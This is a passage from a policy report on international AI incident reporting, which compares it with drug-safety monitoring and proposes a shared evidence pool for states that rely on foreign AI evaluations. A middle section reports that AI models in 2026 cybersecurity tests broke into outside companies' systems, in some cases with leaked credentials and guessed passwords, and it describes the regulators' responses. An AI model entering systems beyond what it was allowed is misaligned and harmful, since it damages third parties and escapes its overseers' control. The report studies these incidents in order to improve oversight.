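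The exercise is more convincing about the weaknesses of existing rules. Gomez and colleagues identify four ways the EU's AI Act and SB 53 are likely to miss serious incidents.

First, most of the duties begin only after harm is confirmed, but a developer may see its model give someone instructions for a weapon and never learn what that person did next.

The laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate as moderate harm, but none would reach a threshold meant for catastrophes on its own. European financial firms, by contrast, must count computer failures together when they have the same root cause.

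Some thresholds are hard to apply. For example, a developer cannot easily tell from its data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but very high. The financial rules use lower thresholds that a firm can check, such as whether a failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours.

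The last weakness concerns ongoing harm with no clear start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around half a million people, showed possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Treating this as an international incident would produce an alert every week, which governments would soon stop reading, but excluding it would leave them uninformed. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which accept a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. Developers would agree on definitions, measure the harm continuously and report an abnormal change. For example, if the limit were 0.10%, a rise from 0.07% to 0.12% would trigger a report, although it would not show whether the chatbot had caused the rise.

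This is a sensible approach to slow, widespread harm, but it depends on data that only developers hold. Developers would also help decide what counts as normal unless someone else set the baseline. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to tell anyone.

### How governments learned of the 2026 hacks

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Because the incidents happened in tests rather than in ordinary use of released products, they are weak evidence about harm to users, but they show how news of a serious incident reaches governments when there is no common channel.

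OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar, and by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company whose test environments had been open to the internet by mistake. It managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

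That account doesn't mention any notice to a government. But the next day, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is the best evidence of official notice in any of the cases because it comes from the recipient.

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites people familiar with the matter who said the model had changed another company's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August. Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full account later.

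On 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask whether the company had notified any federal agency and, if so, which one and when. Her letter (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) cites Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC for what had happened, so she was relying on the same news stories as the public. The OECD's incident monitor also relied on them for its entry dated 6 August, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), which has a summary written by AI.

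Google took longest. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, using login details from public repositories in two cases and guessing passwords in the third. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Google knew by July but confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. In the statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said it had made sure the three companies knew. The statement did not mention governments, though Google may have told some privately.

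| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known intrusion | April | Unclear | May |
| Company knew | 24 July | Unclear | By July |
| Public disclosure | 30 July, by the company | 5 August, confirming a press report | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Earlier notice to the European Commission | Yes, according to its officials | Not known | Not known |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests were its first formal step under the Act, and many went to companies that were not involved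 in the hacks.

On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping their developers' control. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security and outside evaluation, but she did not name the companies.

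In early December, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open within weeks. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ‘currently assessing’ OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources also said that the Commission had wanted to know whether the hacks had hit any organisations in the EU. If so, the companies' early notice had not settled one of the first questions a government would have. Anthropic's public account does not name the victims or their countries. In one of its incidents, a malicious package stayed on a public software site for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which could have been in any country.

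The AI Act may not cover such cases. It exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption includes tests of this kind. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also focuses on whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Even if it does, the Act does not oblige the AI Office to warn countries outside the EU, so a ministry in Kenya or Vietnam would most likely have learned about the hacks from the news.

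A faster channel could not have helped before July, because Anthropic did not notice its April intrusion until it searched its records. OpenAI's disclosure made other developers' records much easier to search. It led Anthropic to find three incidents within three days, and Anthropic then urged other developers to make similar checks. Irregular had also run the tests in which Meta's and Google's models got out, so one warning about its test environments was relevant to at least three developers.

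Google stayed silent for a different reason, telling The Wall Street Journal that the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no harm and the model had stopped once it recognised a real company. If companies had to report only confirmed harm, Google could have withheld the case from governments too. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems would have required Google to notify an authority in July.

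## How long drug warnings have taken and how unevenly countries have acted

The 2026 hacks became public within five months of the earliest known intrusions. Drug warnings have usually taken years, and some countries have acted on the same harm decades after others.

### Years from the first report to a warning

Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya (2020), in *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*, planned a worldwide review of drug-safety signals, partly because nobody had systematically measured the time from a suspected reaction to a signal. In 2024, researchers from UMC and the University of Oxford published such measurements for 4,520 of the review's signals from 1986 to 2020. They excluded more than 6,000 others from studies that tested statistical methods, because those studies contained no call for action.

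For each signal, the researchers compared the year VigiBase received its first report of that drug and reaction with the year anyone first communicated the signal. The median interval was 9 to 10 years. Waiting for more reports explains only part of the delay, because the median was still 7 years from the year VigiBase held three reports and 6 years from the year the drug-reaction pair became disproportionate. Only 54% of the signals were disproportionate in VigiBase by the time someone communicated them, so statistical screening alone would have missed many of the rest.

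These figures do not measure UMC's own speed, because the analysis counted warnings from regulators, national centres and academic researchers, including those published in medical journals, in the same way as UMC's. Measuring from the first report is also harsh, since a single case may be a coincidence and nobody could reasonably have issued a warning that year.

The median wait seems to have grown from 4 or 5 years for signals communicated up to 2005 to 9 or 10 years for later ones. Regulators didn't necessarily become slower. VigiBase's reports go back to 1968, so the longest possible wait was 22 years for a signal communicated in 1990 and 52 years for one communicated in 2020. About 64% of the later signals also involved a product launched at least ten years earlier, compared with 49% of those up to 2005.

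### Do better reports bring faster warnings?

The researchers also averaged the completeness scores of the reports behind each signal. Signals with well-documented reports came much sooner, whether or not the reaction was on EMA's list of designated medical events.

| Average completeness score | Median wait, reactions on EMA's list | Median wait, other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 2 years | 3 years |
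| 0.47 to 0.80 | 9 years | 8 years |
| 0.46 or less | 10 years | 10 years |

Better reports probably help, but the study does not establish that they would save six or seven years. The researchers only observed the link and did not test what happens when a national centre improves its reports. A company that watches a new drug closely may collect fuller reports and also look harder for signals, in which case its attention would explain both the better reports and the earlier detection.

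The number of reports could also explain part of the pattern. Three good reports can average more than 0.8 much more easily than 300 reports from dozens of countries can. Signals communicated early have had little time to collect reports, so their averages are more likely to be very high or very low by chance.

EMA's list made little difference to the timing. Signals about listed reactions had a median of 15 reports behind them, compared with 20 for the others, even though the list is based on the idea that one report can be enough. Many of the signals came from outside the EU, where nobody had to use the list, so this is not a fair test of how well it works in Europe. Still, a similar list of grave AI events would save time only if somebody had the job of reading the first report.

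### From a signal to the package leaflet

A safety signal benefits patients only when somebody acts on it. In *Signals from the Dutch national spontaneous reporting system*, van Hunsel, de Jong and colleagues followed all 203 signals that the Dutch drug-safety centre sent to the national regulator between 2008 and 2017. The regulator proposed some action for 89% of them. For medicines with an EU-wide licence, 16 of 61 signals led to a change in the official product information. These changes took a median of 361 days, and the slowest took almost five years.

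For medicines with national licences, 87 of 142 signals led to a change, but van Hunsel and colleagues couldn't measure how long the changes took because the regulator's website shows only the latest version of each document. Some of the signals that led to no change may have been wrong. Among the signals that could be timed, those that led to a change still took about a year to complete this step, in a rich country with experienced staff.

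A change to the product information can also leave out what a doctor needs to know. Sartori, Fusaroli and colleagues (2026), in *International Medicinal Product Information Documents*, took 627 signals that regulators or drug-safety centres had communicated between 2014 and 2019 and checked the product information documents for the same medicines in 18 places, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya, at the end of 2024. In the median place, only 30% of the documents gave reasonably complete instructions for preventing or limiting the reaction, and 22% did so for monitoring patients. Canada and the EU did best. The researchers chose the thresholds for "reasonably complete" themselves, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. They had tried 35 regulators' websites, and 11 had no such documents.

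### Withdrawn in one country, on sale in another

The strongest response to a harm is to take the medicine off the market. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched WHO's records, regulators' websites, textbooks and journals for medicines that regulators or companies had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Of the 462 they found, 43 were withdrawn worldwide, 240 in two or more countries but not worldwide, and 179 in only one country.

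| Continent | Countries | Medicines withdrawn in at least one country |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 50 | 309 |
| Asia | 46 | 150 |
| North America | 23 | 134 |
| South America | 12 | 65 |
| Africa | 54 | 63 |
| Australasia and Oceania | 11 | 32 |

The continental figures leave out the 43 worldwide withdrawals. Africa had about as many withdrawals as South America, which has less than a quarter as many countries. But a medicine counts the same whether only Nigeria or all 54 African countries withdrew it, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical African regulator does.

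Some of the unevenness comes from where drugs were sold and how withdrawals were recorded. A country cannot withdraw a drug that nobody sold there. Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on where each medicine had been approved, and many of the 179 single-country withdrawals may concern products sold in only one or two countries. Records are also incomplete. In 2009 more than half of African countries had no website for their medicines regulator, and the WHO lists had no information about withdrawals in Burundi, the Central African Republic or Somalia.

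Regulators can also reasonably disagree about the same evidence. If a cheap drug has a rare but serious side effect and the safer alternative costs ten times as much, withdrawing the cheap drug may do more harm in a poor country than in a rich one. The diabetes drug troglitazone was withdrawn in Britain because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States at first kept it on sale and required doctors to monitor patients' livers more closely.

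These explanations don't cover everything. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, found 16 that stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. One was the painkiller metamizole. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India acted only in the 2010s, and other countries kept the drug with a changed label. Researchers have disputed whether the harm is more common in some populations than in others. Sweden reversed its decision twice even though it hosts UMC, so sharing evidence does not guarantee agreement about how to act on it.

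Even the first country to act was often slow. Of the 81 drugs in the study launched after 1950, 31 were first withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 later. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement over sixty years, although companies and doctors had begun to report deaths sooner after a drug's launch. Hindsight makes these delays look worse than they were, because the study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. For some other drugs, the first reported death turned out to be a coincidence, and an authority that withdrew every drug at that point would have removed many good ones.

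### What poorer countries do with foreign warnings

Onakpoya and colleagues point out that many African regulators license imported medicines that another authority has already assessed, often in a different population. These regulators are in much the same position as a ministry that relies on a foreign AI evaluation, so it matters whether warnings reach them and whether they can act on them.

*Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 50 specialists from 34 such countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. All 50 said their country had a working procedure for collecting reports. Only 27 said the same about detecting signals, and 14 about weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks. Half thought their country had enough competent staff. Most safety decisions began with an action in a richer country,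 and one interviewee complained that many were "copied from developed countries".

A regulator with three drug-safety officers can protect its patients with very little work by copying a sound foreign warning. Relying on copying becomes a problem when a medicine is used mainly in poor countries, as many malaria drugs are, because there may be no richer regulator to copy.

Peru shows that a country can act on foreign evidence without waiting for its own patients to be harmed. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* examined 100 safety notices from Peru's regulator and 53 from Chile's. Of the Peruvian notices, 90 announced a change to the product information, and the study's table marks only one as based on a local report. Only 10 of Chile's notices announced such a change, and most specified no regulatory action. An announcement does not prove that every company changed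 its leaflet.

Other countries receive or produce very little drug-safety evidence that they can use. Tiemersma, Ali and colleagues visited Eswatini, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania in 2018 for *Baseline assessment of pharmacovigilance activities in four sub-Saharan African countries* (2021). Over the previous five years, Nigeria and Ethiopia had detected no signals, and Eswatini had detected two, neither from its own data. Ethiopia had nevertheless taken 31 regulatory actions, so it must have learned of the problems behind them in some other way.

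The visits also revealed more ordinary obstacles. Ethiopia, with about 105 million people, received 706 reports in 2017 and formally assessed the cause in only ten. Nigeria's tuberculosis programme received 1,210 reports about its patients but forwarded just 156 to the medicines regulator. A law in Eswatini required the government to set up a regulator, but there was no money for one. Ethiopia and Tanzania published safety bulletins less often than they intended, and Tiemersma and colleagues concluded that new information did not easily reach doctors and patients.

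*Strengths and Weaknesses of the Pharmacovigilance Systems in Three Arab Countries* reports that neither Oman nor Kuwait had found a signal in five years, perhaps because each has only a few million inhabitants. In Jordan, staff blamed the small number and poor quality of the reports they received. In *A Systematic Review of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Developing Countries*, Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle (2022) scored 51 countries on 63 WHO indicators, and the average score was below 15. They gave a zero wherever published research had no answer, so a low score can mean that nobody has studied the country.

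None of these studies measured how often poorer regulators open VigiLyze, how many of UMC's signals they read, or how soon they act on one. In the survey by Menang and colleagues, 64% of respondents named VigiBase or VigiFlow as their national database, but storing reports there doesn't mean they use the warnings. The studies also rarely distinguish warnings that came through the WHO programme from those an official found on the American regulator's website.

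### A harm found by pooling, and a late signal

Artesunate with amodiaquine is a common malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2012 a researcher noticed 49 reports in VigiBase of sudden movement disorders in people who had taken it, including six children. Eight African countries had contributed the reports, about six each on average. The reports and the manufacturer's own data led to a new warning in the package insert. According to *Optimizing the East African Community's Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative in 2020–2022*, probably no one would have found the link without those countries' reports. Rich countries have little malaria, so they could not have supplied the evidence.

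The case is persuasive but not conclusive, because Menang and colleagues cite a signal of the same reactions from Eritrea. Apparently, one country with good reporting could also find the problem. Pooling reports may have brought the warning forward by years or only by months.

Statistical screening would have flagged a risk of the diabetes drug exenatide only after the American regulator had warned about it. The drug went on sale in the United States in April 2005, and the regulator warned about inflammation of the pancreas in October 2007. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, used the regulator's database to calculate what three common statistical measures, including UMC's information component, would have shown every three months. None would have flagged the combination until 2008, so the regulator evidently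 had other evidence. The database was American rather than VigiBase, but it contained millions of reports, so a general lack of data cannot explain the delay.

Slow reporting was probably one reason. The median time from the start of a patient's illness to the report was 238 days before the warning and 87 days afterwards. Hashiguchi and colleagues estimated that if every report had arrived within 15 days of the start of the illness, the combination would have stood out within five months of the drug's launch, instead of 33 to 44 months.

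That estimate is too optimistic because it moves the existing reports to earlier dates, which assumes that doctors would have suspected the drug straight away. Some may have made the connection only when they read the regulator's warning and remembered a patient from two years before. No reporting system could have collected those cases in 2005.

Nobody knows how many warnings would have come later, or never, without the WHO programme. Almost every country now belongs, so there are few non-members to compare against. Researchers could instead check whether countries updated their drug leaflets faster after joining than before. They would have to account for the new staff and laws that governments often add when they join, either of which could also explain an improvement.

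### Warnings that arrive after the model has gone

A drug warning that takes nine years can still protect patients, because doctors may go on prescribing the drug for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. Mythos 5, which attacked outsiders in the UK institute's test in July 2026, had two successors by the end of that year. A developer that replaces its model every six months would do so 18 times during a nine-year delay, and four times even during the two-year wait for well-documented drug signals. It would typically do so twice in the time that the Dutch leaflet changes alone take.

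A late warning would still be useful if newer models had the same fault. Suppose each replacement keeps a given fault with probability q, independently of earlier replacements. The fault then remains after n replacements with probability qⁿ.

| Time until the warning | Replacements | Fault remains if q = 0.9 | Fault remains if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 year | 2 | 81% | 25% |
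| 2 years | 4 | 66% | 6% |
| 9 years | 18 | 15% | Almost 0% |

The probabilities are invented, and the real ones surely differ from fault to fault. A developer that reuses its training data and methods may repeat a weakness, such as misreading decimal commas, in several versions, but it may block a widely publicised trick within days. Old versions can also stay in use after newer ones are released. If a service runs an openly released model on its own computers, the fault remains until that service changes something.

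The drug figures are therefore a poor forecast for AI, and they may overstate how long evidence of rare harms would take to accumulate. A new medicine can take years to reach enough patients for a rare reaction to appear. A new version of a popular chatbot can reach millions of people in a day, so there could be enough reports to reveal a rare harm in weeks if people send them.

### How much time could digital logs save?

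AI leaves digital traces, so companies' logs could fill many of the gaps that lower a drug report's completeness score. Whether this would speed up warnings about AI depends on whether more complete reports save time.

Logs help much less with noticing the harm, since somebody still has to connect the farmer's poisoning with the advice. Judging by the American data, this can take months. Besides exenatide, Hashiguchi and colleagues studied liver injury with the antibiotic telithromycin and suicidal behaviour with the stop-smoking drug varenicline. Even on the generous assumption that every report arrived within 15 days, these combinations would have stood out only 7 to 12 months after launch, when an AI model with a six-month life would no longer be in use.

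Investigators of AI harm could save the most time during assessment, because they can replay a conversation instead of waiting for a patient who happens to take a drug again. However, assessment takes up only part of the six years between a drug and a reaction being reported together disproportionately often and a warning being issued. For much of that period, perhaps nobody was looking at the combination, and replaying conversations cannot help until someone opens a case.

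Correcting the product could also be faster. A developer can change a model on its own computers in a day, and every service that uses that copy receives the correction. The Dutch leaflet changes took about a year. Services that run their own copies of a model have to learn of the fault and make the change themselves, and their governments may have as few people to check that they do as Ethiopia had to assess its drug reports.

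These savings could plausibly cut the wait from years to weeks for a fault that is visible in the conversation, such as a wrong dose, provided someone reports the first injury. They would help far less with a harm that develops slowly. If a chatbot gradually makes some lonely users more dependent on it, the version that started the problem may have been replaced several times before a relative or doctor thinks to report it.

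## How a state that relies on foreign AI evaluations could use shared evidence

A ministry that approved an AI service based on a foreign evaluation needs to know whether that evaluation still applies to what its citizens are using. The people who know are usually abroad, and no group of countries appears to have an arrangement for asking them. The arrangement proposed below is modeled on shared drug-safety databases.

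1. Each country names a contact point, which receives reports of AI harm and answers questions from abroad.
2. The contact point writes a case record that names the foreign evaluation the government relied on, as well as the model.
3. The record goes into a pool that every contact point can search.
4. Specialists from several countries assess the case together with any similar ones.
5. They send their findings to the evaluating institute, the developer and every country that relied on the same evaluation.
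6. The institute and the developer each reply to the reporting country within 14 days. They say what they will do and by when, or why they will do nothing.

Most of these steps copy the WHO programme, but naming the evaluation in the record and sending a dated reply are additions. A medicines regulator can raise a UMC warning with the companies that sell the drug in its market, but a health ministry that buys a chatbot service from a local firm may have no dealings with the model's developer, so it needs a promise that somebody will answer.

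The contact point could be an office that already exists. Wei and Heim describe the National Response Center of the US Coast Guard, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each one to the right agency. With a similar office for AI, a nurse could report a chatbot's mistake without having to work out whether the health ministry or the telecoms regulator should handle it. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, suggests building on national computer incident response teams, which the UN's telecommunications agency already helps countries to set up. These teams know more about cybersecurity than medicine, so they would have to pass medical cases to someone else.

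### Published proposals with similar steps

The closest match is *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal under which governments would report serious AI incidents to each other through secure national points of contact. They would send a short summary describing the model, the failure, its effects and whether anyone had contained it. The threshold is death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or more than an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure. This is far lower than California's threshold, but it still excludes a case with only one hospitalized patient. Reports would be due within 48 hours of the incident itself, so a government that first learns of a poisoning a week later would already have missed the deadline.

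*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) also proposes contact points inside AI developers, with phone lines staffed day and night. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate any containment. A state that relies on foreign evaluations would benefit from these lines if foreign contact points could also call them.

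*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes a version of drug monitoring for AI that would send findings to the organisations that use a model, their sector regulators and national cybersecurity bodies. It requires evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they judge. An institute has a similar conflict of interest when someone questions its evaluation, so it should give its test records to the joint assessors and let them judge the evaluation.

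### A clinic assistant that tells patients to stop their insulin

The following case is invented. A country of 900,000 people gives patients at its public clinics an AI assistant they can text with questions about their treatment. A local company runs it on a foreign developer's model. The health ministry approved the assistant in March because an evaluation institute abroad had tested the model in January, including on 2,000 medical questions, and found few errors.

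In June, just before a religious fast, patients with diabetes ask the assistant whether to change their insulin. Many of them should take less, with a doctor's guidance, but the assistant tells some of them to stop taking it. People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within a day or two without insulin, and two patients end up in hospital.

A nurse calls the contact point, which records the case, the time of the messages and the name of the January evaluation. That evening the ministry switches off all answers about medicines but lets patients keep booking appointments. The local company finds 340 people in its logs who asked about insulin, and the ministry texts them all.

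Two days later the contact point searches the pool for the evaluation and finds that eight other governments relied on it. One of them, whose country has a closely related language, has recorded the case of a man who stopped taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice. The two cases involve different diseases and drugs, so a search for insulin would have missed the second.

Assessors from three countries take up both cases. They ask the assistant the patients' question 500 times, and in 110 of its answers the assistant tells the patient to stop. The developer still offers the January version to customers, so the assessors can test four explanations.

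| Possible cause | Comparison | Dangerous answers per 500 | Countries it would concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's test was faulty | Put the institute's own insulin questions to the January version | 2 | All that relied on the evaluation |
| The developer changed the model | Put the patients' question to the January version | 105 | All that use the newer version |
| The service uses the model in a new way | Remove the service's instructions and tools | 108 | Those with a similar service |
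| The model fails in the national language | Ask the patients' question in English | 3 | Those with the same or a related language |

The institute's test was sound within its limits, because the January version does answer the institute's questions safely. But that version gives patients the dangerous answer almost as often as the current one does, so the update did not cause the problem. Neither did the service's instructions. The problem nearly disappears in English. A native speaker of the patients' language reads the answers and sees that they are dangerous because the model uses a verb that means "stop" where it should say "reduce".

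The institute still needs to correct its summary, which didn't mention that all 2,000 of its medical questions were in English, and the ministry took the result as a general one. The ministry could also have protected itself with a short test. At an error rate of 22%, asking the insulin question twenty times would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.78^20), although somebody would have had to think of asking about insulin and fasting.

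Both replies arrive within the 14 days. The developer promises a correction in six weeks. The institute adds the languages to its summary and offers to test the two that failed, if the ministries can find native speakers to mark the answers. A small state can provide speakers whom an institute cannot easily find at home. An institute with limited time could also use the pool to decide which languages and tasks to test next.

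After the correction, the assessors ask the question another 500 times and get no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or up to 60 dangerous answers a year if patients ask 10,000 such questions annually. The ministry switches the medicine answers back on but has a pharmacist check any that tell a patient to change a dose. It records that decision in the pool. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, members of the WHO programme may do the same with changes to a drug's label.

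### What the state can do by itself

The ministry in this case used most of the measures open to a relying state:

- Suspend public use. The government needs nobody's permission to switch off its own service, though patients lose whatever help it gave them.
- Impose conditions, such as a human check or a ban on certain topics. This keeps the service running but costs staff time.
- Warn users. This takes hours if the service has their telephone numbers and may fail if it doesn't.
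- Request a retest. The institute can refuse, and the developer may have retired the version in question.
- Restrict access for everyone in the country. This needs a law, also stops harmless uses, and cannot reach openly released models on people's own computers.

Governments have already used the last of these. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because of the sexualised deepfakes. Malaysia and the Philippines followed, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks, once the company had confirmed extra safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block after three weeks in return for a written commitment, and said it would keep checking the company's measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

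These governments got promises from a foreign company within weeks and without any power over its model. But Indonesia is one of the world's most populous countries, and regulators elsewhere were condemning the same images at the same time, so the case is weak evidence of what a country of 900,000 could achieve alone. The images were also public and caused a worldwide scandal, which a wrong verb in a private text message would not have done. Malaysia's regulator did not describe the new safeguards, so other governments could not judge whether they worked.

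### The leverage of Brussels and Washington

The European Commission can do much more. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about the most advanced models, obtain access to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers when talking is not enough. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion.

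A small state has nothing comparable. If a model has 300 million users, a country of 900,000 people could supply at most 0.3% of them. It could send its evidence to the European Commission, and any correction the Commission obtained might reach the state's citizens if the developer runs the same version everywhere. But Christoph describes the responsible unit as small for its task, and two insulin cases in a language few Europeans speak would probably be a low priority.

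The United States has acted faster than the Commission. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security without giving details, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account.

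The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A ministry that trusted those tests would have lost access to the model overnight without learning which test result no longer held. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get access and lost it within days. On 26 June the US government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and at the end of the month it lifted the order. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

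If the clinic assistant had run on Fable 5, patients would have been without it for almost three weeks. A state that relies on foreign evaluations therefore needs a fallback, such as a second model or a staffed telephone line, even if no fault ever appears in its own reports.

### How much test information the United States shares

The dated reply works only if the evaluating institute is free to send one. The US government's main AI testing unit is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal.

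The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It also classified the process for assessing the models' cyber capabilities. The White House decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and nobody outside knew whether a foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" with early access. Company representatives could read the document at a meeting but could not photograph it. The framework contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

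Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records included the seven-page framework and 28 messages that told AI companies which partners could have early access. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it had made an agreement with the non-profit in September, after the lawsuit, but still declined to produce the key documents.

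All this is evidence of secrecy towards the public. It is weaker evidence of what American officials tell close allies in private, and they may tell some of them a good deal. A small health ministry without such ties cannot rely on being told.

Full publication might not help that ministry much either. The framework covers closed models that pose national security risks and leaves out openly released ones, according to an August article (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A test for cyberattacks would not have caught the wrong verb, and a country that runs a Chinese open model would find nothing about that model.

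### Reasons to keep quiet

A host state may want to protect a company that brings it tax revenue and influence, but it can also have a good reason for secrecy, such as stopping other attackers from learning a way around a model's safeguards. The institute could keep the method secret and still announce that its January evaluation no longer holds for the current version, so that a ministry would know to stop relying on it.

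Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid inviting reports that could make them look bad. The evaluating institute and the ministry that chose the service have the same temptation.

Developers worry about lawsuits, and vague rules make it easy for companies to say little. When American carmakers were unsure which documents about defects they had to hand over, they denied that defects existed and sent misleading answers, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. One later recalled its cars for the fault it had denied. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. This gives careful companies a reason to support a reporting rule for the whole industry,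 but not much reason to start reporting before the others do.

Small states can gain by leaving investigations to others. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and saves each of ten countries $5,000. Together they gain $30,000, but a country that pays for it alone loses $15,000, so each would rather wait for another to do it. If they split the cost, each pays $2,000 and gains $3,000. Joint assessment therefore needs a common budget as well as a common database. Even with a shared budget, a government may hesitate to accuse a company based in a state it depends on for aid or defence.

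### Ways to get people to share

A law could reassure developers by stopping courts and regulators from using a company's report against it, while leaving the logs and other original evidence open to victims. If the law also shielded that evidence, a company could hide a fault by reporting it. The reports should be confidential, but the pool's staff should know who sent them. Anonymous reports make follow-up difficult, and the assessors in the insulin case could have done nothing without the logs.

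The US National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, lets outside experts and interested parties join its investigations. Wei and Heim report that they are more willing to take part because they get to see the evidence. A developer might also join an assessment of its own model for this reason, though it should have no vote on the outcome.

Another approach is to give access only to countries that contribute. The WHO programme works partly on this basis, but a strict version would be unfair to small countries. The country with 200,000 users in the earlier example expects 0.24 reports a year, so it has a 79% chance of having nothing to send in a given year. Access should instead depend on keeping a working contact point, answering questions promptly and filing a quarterly return, even when there are no reports to include. A country that fails to do this could lose access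 to searches and training, but it should still receive urgent warnings, because its patients did not decide to withhold anything.

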